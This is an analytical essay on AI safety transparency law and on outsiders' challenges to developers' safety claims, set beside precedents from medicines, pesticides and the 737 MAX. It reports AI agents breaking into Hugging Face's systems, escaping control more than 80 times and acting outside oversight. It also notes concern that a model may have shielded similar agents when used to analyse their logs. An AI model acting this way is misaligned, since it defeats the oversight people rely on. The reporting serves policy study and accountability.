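Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify", a phrase that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied to AI before the bill passed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* gives the fullest version of the argument. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law produces evidence in the meantime. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check what they say.

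Scores on hacking tests change quickly, which supports writing flexible laws rather than fixed thresholds. OpenAI's score on one capture-the-flag exercise nearly tripled in three months of 2025. If California had written a threshold for that exercise into law that summer, officials might soon have been enforcing an outdated standard. Flexible bills are also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills modelled on industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

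Critics object that SB 53 relies heavily on trusting companies and requires very little verification. The company chooses the tests, runs them, judges the results and writes the summary. Gallagher cites Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, as saying that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure.

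His remark suggests that strict consequences can tempt a company to underrate its own model, which is a reason for flexible rules. But it also supports outside checks, because the temptation exists when the company judges its own results. An outside examiner who loses nothing from a high score would feel much less of it. A state can let developers choose their tests and still require someone else to check them, so the need for flexibility does not justify leaving verification to the developer. The Carnegie report itself accepts that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation.

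### New York, Illinois and audits

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended the following March, is much like SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In Gallagher's view, it also leaves companies to decide what the rules say and to check whether they comply.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must have one every year from 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review. The public will get a redacted summary of each audit, while the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General will get the full report. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. As in California, only the Attorney General can enforce these duties.

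An Illinois audit could give officials grounds for suspicion, which SB 53 often won't do. But the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, which is easy to do if the framework is vague. Gallagher expects that an auditor comparing Anthropic's conduct with its compliance framework would probably find no violation. Financial auditors have less of this problem because an independent board writes the accounting standards they apply.

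California has regulated auditors before requiring audits. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, which Mondaq describes. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. Auditors may not have financial or business interests that would be expected to impair their objectivity, which might rule out an arrangement like Accenture's with Anthropic. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its own safety standards.

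SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations. They must report to the state each year on their methods and any funding that bears on their independence. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but doing so may help them in court, because SB 813 makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from their models. After the break-ins, Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027 and to complete key work on the register by that December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

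### California's November proposals

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would go much further, though most would need new legislation. The state would set baseline safety standards for companies, according to the announcement in Random Lengths News. Licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

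| | California now (SB 53) | Illinois from 2028 (SB 315) | California proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety rules | The developer | The developer | The state sets a baseline |
| Outside checks | None required | Annual audit against the developer's framework | Continuing assessment by licensed organisations |
| Who sees the findings | No required findings | The state in full, the public in a redacted summary | Regulators, unredacted |
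| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 48 hours |

CalMatters reports that the recommendations also include extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and having the state consider assigning auditors to companies. With state standards, an auditor could judge whether a developer's threshold was too high, as well as whether the developer had ignored it. That would answer Gallagher's main objection if officials could write good standards and keep them up to date. The concern raised in the Carnegie report about locking in bad rules applies fully here.

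The idea of state-supervised private verifiers has links to the industry. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations, had earlier proposed a similar system with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under that system, the government would set the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to find ways to achieve them. Anthropic welcomed the November report. These links do not count against the idea, which would put Anthropic under closer scrutiny than it faces now, but legislators should probably also hear from people who had no part in designing it.

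### The federal position

No federal law imposes a general duty on developers to publish safety evaluations. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing advanced models, works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security. After the 2026 break-ins, the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary commitment to have independent auditors evaluate their models, but this creates no legal duty that a regulator could enforce.

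The White House issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. In March 2026 it asked Congress to override those laws but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. Members of both parties have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require model cards, risk-management frameworks and independent audits under one national standard, according to the National Law Review.

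The two largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both say they want a national law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes building one on the state laws. Anthropic argues that Congress should override the states only with a rigorous system at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. The details matter to outsiders because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A national law that required only a published framework could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

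## What happened when outsiders challenged developers' safety claims

Less than six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group has also challenged Google and xAI. It is a party to these disputes, so its account needs as much checking as a developer's.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". Most of the safeguards it described protect against misuse by customers. For example, a second system monitors conversations, and heavy users of advanced hacking features have to verify their identity.

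The Midas Project compared the card with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and argued that another kind of safeguard required by the framework was missing: protection against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. SB 53 makes large developers follow their published frameworks, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

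OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note near the end of the card. It wrote that the framework's wording "is ambiguous, and could give the impression that safeguards will be required" whenever the company internally uses a model rated High in cybersecurity. It said the "intended meaning" was to require these safeguards only when High ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and said the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher says that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed with Calvin. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but it is unclear whether they would treat a safety framework the same way.

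Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests computer tasks done through typed commands, and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't show the ability was absent, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

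The card contains evidence for both sides. In simulated network attacks, OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found the model still making discoveries after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by the security company Irregular, and in Irregular's other tests it sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions. Without a threshold, outsiders can argue about this evidence but can't say what result would settle the question.

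Gallagher's account of the card is mostly accurate, but it understates one of OpenAI's admissions. Gallagher writes that OpenAI acknowledged its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and did not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report. If the framework did require these safeguards, OpenAI came close to conceding that it did not have them. Gallagher also leaves out that OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, without definitive evidence. A company that faces legal accusations after a cautious rating may be less cautious next time.

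OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", and the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling has followed. The Midas Project had access to both documents and understood them well enough to compare them, but it had no standing to demand a decision. The clearest consequence was OpenAI's promise to improve the wording. OpenAI has since designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that counts under SB 53, so a similar complaint today would have to be based on that document's looser language.

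### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the older model's tests

A week after the OpenAI release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, the Midas Project asked whether Google had published evaluations for this update.

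A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

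The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. The comparison of scores is also loose, because it compares Deep Think with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro rather than with the previous version of Deep Think. Google's first answer is weak even if true, because the promise depends on how much performance has risen, regardless of whether the underlying model is new. Google's second answer is better, because in the passage Gallagher quotes, Google commits to doing evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them.

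The Midas Project got two replies, more than many critics get. The challenge then failed because outsiders could not see the additional evaluations or confirm which model they had been using. No authority has publicly decided whether Google kept its promise.

### xAI's 50% limit

xAI's safety framework of August 2025 contained an unusually simple rule. According to Gallagher, the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models say things they have otherwise indicated are false. One week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

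The Midas Project needed only those two numbers to make its case. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that takes actions on a computer. xAI may be right that a test of dishonest statements poorly predicts a coding tool's behaviour, but that would be a reason to add an exception to the limit before releasing the model.

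xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but presumably means a dishonesty rate, because otherwise the model would have been over the limit. A score this close to the limit leaves room for doubt. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be above 50%.

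This claim was the easiest to test, but the challenge had no visible effect. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released the coding model, so the Attorney General could not have enforced the limit under that law either.

### Whether OpenAI had already built a Critical model

The argument about OpenAI's framework resumed in July 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI rated its newest public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. In its framework, the company promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards.

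A model can meet OpenAI's Critical definition by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" or, given only a general goal, by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets. Calvin said the model involved looked "awfully like" it met the definition, and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported that view. Both spoke to Nolan for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026).

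Johnston also pointed out a weakness in the argument. The phrase "all severity levels" might require the model to find flaws that give an attacker control of an operating system's core, and it was unclear whether the incident had involved any. The second part of the definition avoids this problem, but people could argue just as long about what counts as a "novel" strategy or a "hardened" target.

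OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised to publish a technical report after a review. In August it said that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High. It could not rule out Critical for the forthcoming Astra, which had played no part in the incident. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype it never intended to release. In September OpenAI announced Astra as its first Critical model, which implied that the prototype had not reached the threshold. Outsiders can't test that judgement because they have never been able to use the prototype.

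Johnston also used the incident to reopen the February dispute. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The agents in July had reportedly operated independently for days, so Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now". The July incident involved different models, so it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to use the same defence for the newer models. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

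In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This was a bigger change than any of the Midas Project's earlier complaints had produced, though the break-in and Astra's abilities probably influenced the decision more than the critics did.

### Two reports on the same incident

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its report, OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs and that a monitoring tool had sent it an alert on 27 June, as Axios describes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

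Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Readers can therefore give those conclusions more weight than if the report had not addressed the redactions.

Greenblatt (2026) notes in a blog post about the findings that OpenAI had defined the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The June alert came before that period. Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and that confirming its claims was outside their task. The outside report covers the agents' behaviour during one week and does not check OpenAI's account of how it missed the warnings, though readers might assume that it does because the two reports were published on the same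 day.

In addition to its redactions, OpenAI gave the investigators comments that led them to change some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Such comments are normal when a company checks a draft for mistakes, but readers can't tell whether a given change corrected an error or softened a criticism.

On LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation* objected that the team had analysed the agents' records with the same model responsible for some of the misconduct. If that model had been deliberately protecting agents like itself, this method could have failed badly. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the planned two days proved too short. Both points are fair. The investigators got more access than first agreed, but only because OpenAI chose to give it.

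### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta could demand documents before he sued, although SB 53 itself did not provide a way to do so. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit on 16 November.

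The title page of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older areas of law, unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither requires the state to show that OpenAI broke a promise in a safety framework, so Bonta can avoid much of the argument about what "ambiguous" wording meant.

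California's case challenges OpenAI's public safety claims. The state alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's published reports, according to NPR. Using these reports as evidence may make other companies more reluctant to publish frank accounts of their failures, even though OpenAI's candour helped make it possible to contest its claims.

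California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are incidents OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. A public list briefly describing each incident would let people judge, but California says OpenAI refused to give even the state detailed information about all of them.

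California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* reports that Attorney General Bonta's office is still waiting for answers to "detailed questions". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed this account, telling NPR that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the technical and independent reports as evidence of openness, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

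Pusateri has a point about other companies. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked into places they should not have. METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A widespread problem would not make a misleading statement true, though it might affect how a judge views OpenAI's conduct.

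California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger total, but the orders would probably still matter more than the penalties.

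No court has ruled on any of the allegations. If the case continues, OpenAI will have to answer them before a judge, which none of its earlier critics could make it do. Of the five conditions, the case meets standing because the Attorney General brought it. Access is still in dispute, and consequence depends on the result.

Private groups have also sued developers. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. SB 53 gives such groups no right to sue over a safety framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice it objects to. That requirement could be a serious obstacle for groups mainly concerned about a future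 catastrophe. If a court accepts their case, though, other outsiders would have a route to standing that SB 53 does not offer.

### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission and other states

In a similar move, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

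The FTC has not publicly identified any safety claim that it considers false. It is investigating under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which suits claims that a company made to its customers. For example, if a developer advertised constant monitoring but its records showed long gaps, officials would not need to settle any scientific question. That power is less suited to deciding whether a biology threshold is too high. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The agency has announced no findings, and outsiders cannot see what the companies have handed over.

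Fifteen state attorneys general wrote jointly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes their demand for transparency about the Hugging Face incident. Alabama then issued a subpoena with 16 requests, six of which copied the letter's wording almost exactly, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*. OpenAI said it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities and publish the findings.

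Alabama's request for names could lead investigators to the people who know most about what went wrong. It could also discourage employees from raising concerns in writing if they expect their names to reach a state prosecutor. A developer might reasonably resist that request while answering the others.

### Precise promises and compulsory powers

In the disputes over safety frameworks, critics could base their challenges on the developers' written promises. The developers mostly replied that those promises did not cover the cases in question.

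| Dispute | What the developer had promised | Why it said the promise did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity | The model lacked long-range autonomy |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | New evaluations after a material rise in performance | The update ran on a model it had already evaluated |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | No release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | The model was for coding |
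| Hugging Face incident | A halt to development at the Critical threshold | It gave critics no direct answer, but rated Sol as High |

Precise wording seems to have attracted these challenges. xAI's critics could make their case with two numbers, while OpenAI's critics had to argue about what "all severity levels" meant. But the Midas Project looks for broken written promises, so its cases would involve written promises whatever else companies were doing wrong. The group would have had little basis for challenging a company that had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, even if that company had behaved worse.

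Making a promise precise also helped the critics less than one might expect. xAI's limit was the clearest of the four promises, but xAI still said the limit did not apply. A numerical limit is hard to enforce if the developer can decide afterwards which models it covers. No developer appears to have withdrawn a model because of the Midas Project's complaints.

In most of these challenges, outsiders compared one text with another, which a careful reader can do without knowing virology or running tests. Disputes about the quality of a test are harder to start. METR told Anthropic that part of a risk report did not support its conclusion, but METR had seen material that the public had not.

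Governments' power to compel answers has had mixed results so far. The figure of more than 80 incidents emerged during a state investigation, and readers could not have worked it out from OpenAI's published documents. It became public only because California sued, since answers to an investigator can otherwise stay confidential for years. But California says its subpoenas produced very little detail. The fullest public evidence about the Hugging Face incident still comes from the two August reports, which OpenAI voluntarily published or allowed while several governments were asking questions. OpenAI may have been more forthcoming because it knew those governments could eventually force it to answer.

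## What disclosure achieved in medicines, pesticides and aviation

Regulators of drugs, pesticides and aircraft have relied on companies' own safety tests for decades. Outsiders have challenged some of those tests with documents they obtained by request, lawsuit or investigation, and enough time has passed to see how those challenges turned out.

| Dispute | What outsiders lacked | Who obtained it | What followed |
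|---|---|---|---|
| Tamiflu | Full reports of the manufacturer's trials | Independent reviewers, after about four years | A less favourable review, but no change in US advice |
| Study 329 | Records of individual patients | Independent researchers, 14 years after the original article | A reversal of the published conclusions |
| Glyphosate | Methods and discussion sections of animal studies | Members of the European Parliament, after three years | New analyses, but no change in the approval |
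| Boeing 737 MAX | An accurate account of a flight-control system | Investigators, after two crashes | A 20-month grounding and a new law |

### Tamiflu and the journal articles

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Roche's antiviral drug Tamiflu. Health agencies expected it to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most of these claims to a single 2003 analysis of ten Roche trials. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

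The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, knew about the same trials but concluded that they had not shown any reduction in complications, and it made Roche say so on the label. But it did not challenge other US agencies when they promised greater benefits. Anyone could have read these doubts on the label, yet governments kept buying the drug for a benefit the FDA had not accepted.

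Doshi and colleagues belonged to Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. Cochrane's 2006 review had relied on the 2003 analysis. For their update, the reviewers wanted the clinical study reports that companies write for regulators. These run to hundreds or thousands of pages and include the trial's protocol, analysis plan and detailed tables. German reviewers who looked for 12 basic facts about each trial's methods and results found complete information on 90% of them in clinical study reports and 46% in journal articles, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

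In December 2009 Roche publicly promised the full reports "within the coming days". It supplied about 3,200 pages, which contained only parts of them. Over the next year and a half it gave a series of reasons for not sending the rest. One was that the reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, which would have barred them from even revealing that it existed. Roche also questioned some reviewers' independence, then wrote that the reviewers already had all the detail they needed and that examining such detail was the regulators' job. Its request to see their plan of analysis first was fair, as the reviewers agreed, and they sent it.

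The European Medicines Agency (EMA) released tens of thousands of pages in 2011, but it did not have full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. This gap weakened Roche's argument that regulators were already checking the evidence.

The reviewers got the full reports after what the medical news site MDedge described as a four-year campaign. They published their results in April 2014 in *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children*. Tamiflu (oseltamivir) shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours on average. The reviewers found no difference in adults' hospital admissions, although these were too rare in the trials to rule out a modest effect. Doctors diagnosed slightly less pneumonia in patients who took the drug, but the difference was not statistically significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The drug caused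 vomiting in about one in 22 adults who took it.

Roche called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending Tamiflu, according to CEBM, an Oxford University research centre. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved the drug from its core list of essential medicines to a secondary one.

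Part of the remaining argument concerned which patients to count. The Cochrane reviewers counted everyone who received treatment, including people who turned out not to have flu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that a later analysis, funded by an unrestricted grant from Roche, found a benefit only in people with laboratory-confirmed flu. Both choices are defensible, because a doctor without a quick test needs to know what happens to everyone who gets the drug, while a hospital with a laboratory can treat only confirmed cases. The full reports let people outside Roche and the regulators join this argument, though they did not settle it.

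### Study 329

In 2001 a journal article presented the antidepressant Paxil as safe and effective for depressed adolescents. It reported the results of Study 329, which SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran with 275 participants. Court documents later showed that a writer at a medical communications company had drafted the article, as *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes.

Independent researchers published a reanalysis in 2015 and concluded that the trial had shown neither safety nor efficacy. They had the original case report forms, which record what happened to each patient, for 34% of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that these forms let them reclassify some side effects, including cases of suicidal behaviour or thinking that the company had filed under "mood lability". A longer summary would have repeated the same mild label. For a test of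 an AI model, the nearest equivalent to these forms is a set of complete transcripts.

By 2015 British and American regulators had been warning about such drugs in young people for more than a decade, so the reanalysis corrected the scientific record more than it changed medical practice. An earlier lawsuit had a larger effect, though on a different drug. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for misleading people about Paxil, and GSK agreed to post details of all its trials online. Other researchers used the posted results to study GSK's diabetes drug Avandia and found signs that it caused heart attacks. Doshi and colleagues call this disclosure critical to uncovering the harm. The EMA suspended Avandia in 2010, but the FDA only restricted it and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of a large trial. An advantage of publishing everything by default is that GSK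 posted the Avandia results without anyone first having to suspect the drug.

### The medicines agency's change of policy

The EMA used to keep trial reports secret. In 2007 it refused a request from Danish researchers for reports on two slimming drugs. They complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies and regarded the agency's repeated refusals as "maladministration". In 2010 the agency gave in and adopted a new policy on access. By 2013 it had released more than 1.9 million pages, according to *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level*. The researchers relied on the general right of access to EU documents, which someone could now use to request a Model Report.

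Since January 2015, a further policy has committed the EMA to publishing anonymised trial reports without waiting for a request (Ferran and Nevitt, 2019, *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*). Companies may redact commercial secrets only if the agency accepts their reasons. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* describes how some companies objected that rivals could use a published report to win approval in another country. That would be a real loss to a company that had paid for the trial.

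The agency suspended most of this publication in 2018 because Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and it was short of staff and had other priorities. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines and restarted in September 2023 with medicines containing new active substances. The policy, which reviewers had fought hard for, had largely stopped working for almost five years.

Publication also achieves little unless somebody reads the documents. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* cites evidence that researchers have published few reanalyses of clinical trials, and that only a minority of these were by entirely independent authors. Reanalysis takes months of skilled work and often confirms the original result, which does little for a researcher's career.

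### Glyphosate

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. EFSA explained that it had considered more evidence, including company studies that the cancer agency had not seen. Outsiders could not check whether those studies justified the different conclusion.

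Four members of the European Parliament asked for the studies in March 2016. That December, EFSA released the raw data and results of 75 unpublished studies but withheld the sections on methods and the discussion of results. It argued that outsiders could check its work without them and that disclosure would harm the companies. The four sued over the 12 most important studies, all on rats or mice, and the General Court ruled for them in March 2019 (*Hautala and Others v EFSA*). Under EU law, commercial interests cannot block access to information about emissions into the environment, and the court held that such information includes studies of what those emissions do to people. EFSA claimed that it had already published enough, but the court treated this as irrelevant.

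According to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies*, the court ruled the same day for Anthony Tweedale, who had asked in 2014 for two toxicity studies behind the official safe daily intake. By then the EU had already made the decision the four members had wanted to influence, renewing glyphosate's approval in December 2017.

Christopher Portier, a statistician who thinks glyphosate causes cancer, had already used the raw data from the first release. In 2017 he sent the European Commission a list of eight increases in tumours that he thought the regulators had missed. De Seze and de Bruijn (2017), replying for EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency, acknowledged that the official assessment reports had not specifically documented seven of the eight. They said the assessors had considered these findings and judged them irrelevant, and they saw no need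 to revisit the conclusions.

One of the eight shows why the two sides could read the same numbers differently. A laboratory gave four groups of 51 male mice increasing doses of glyphosate, starting from zero. Malignant lung tumours appeared in 5, 5, 7 and 11 mice, which looks like a rise with dose. Benign lung tumours appeared in 9, 7, 9 and 4. Because benign tumours of this type can become malignant, the agencies preferred to add the two counts. The totals are 14, 12, 16 and 15, which show no clear rise.

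The agencies also objected that Portier had tested many kinds of tumour. A researcher who runs 100 tests on a harmless substance, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms. The agencies wanted anyone reanalysing the data to choose the method before looking at the results, much as Roche had wanted to see the Cochrane reviewers' plan.

Portier then got redacted versions of some full laboratory reports, which became available after the court ruling. In *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, Portier (2020) reanalysed 13 studies and reported 37 significant tumour findings. For the lung tumours, he calculated from the combined figures that the rise could easily be chance, as the agencies had concluded. His case was stronger where several studies had similar results. When he pooled five studies of one strain of mouse, he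 found that kidney tumours in males rose with dose, though some of those mice had received enormous doses. Portier has disclosed that he consults for law firms involved in glyphosate litigation, so both he and the companies that paid for the original studies had an interest in the result.

The EU renewed glyphosate's approval again in 2023, this time for ten years. Years of disclosure had not changed the decision, though if the regulators were right, even a good challenge should have left it unchanged. Disclosure did lead to a public, point-by-point answer to a critic, which is more than most critics of AI evaluations have received.

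A 2019 EU regulation on transparency in food safety may help future critics more than the court's ruling did. The Commission proposed the regulation in 2018, before the court ruled, after more than a million people signed a petition to ban glyphosate. Since March 2021, EFSA has had to publish the studies in an application early in the assessment, apart from confidential details, so critics can respond before a decision instead of years afterwards. Companies must also register most studies before starting them, which makes it harder to quietly drop a study with bad results.

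### When industry wants the data

Regulators and companies can demand openness too. After Panzacchi and colleagues published an animal study of glyphosate in 2025, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) replied in *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer* that they must release their raw data. It saw no reason to change the official assessment. The request was reasonable, and the cancer agency's defenders had asked much the same of EFSA.

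Such demands can also delay protection. In 1993 Harvard's Six Cities study linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the study to justify stricter limits on pollution, industry groups demanded the raw data, which included confidential health information. Harvard would not publish the data but gave access to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, which answered the scientific objection without exposing anyone's medical history.

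In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose underlying data were not available, which could have weakened the case for many health regulations. A federal court threw out the rule within a month. A similar rule for AI could also weaken the case for regulation, because a regulator might have to disregard worrying results from a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons if nobody could safely publish the questions.

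### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even the regulator lacked important information about the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

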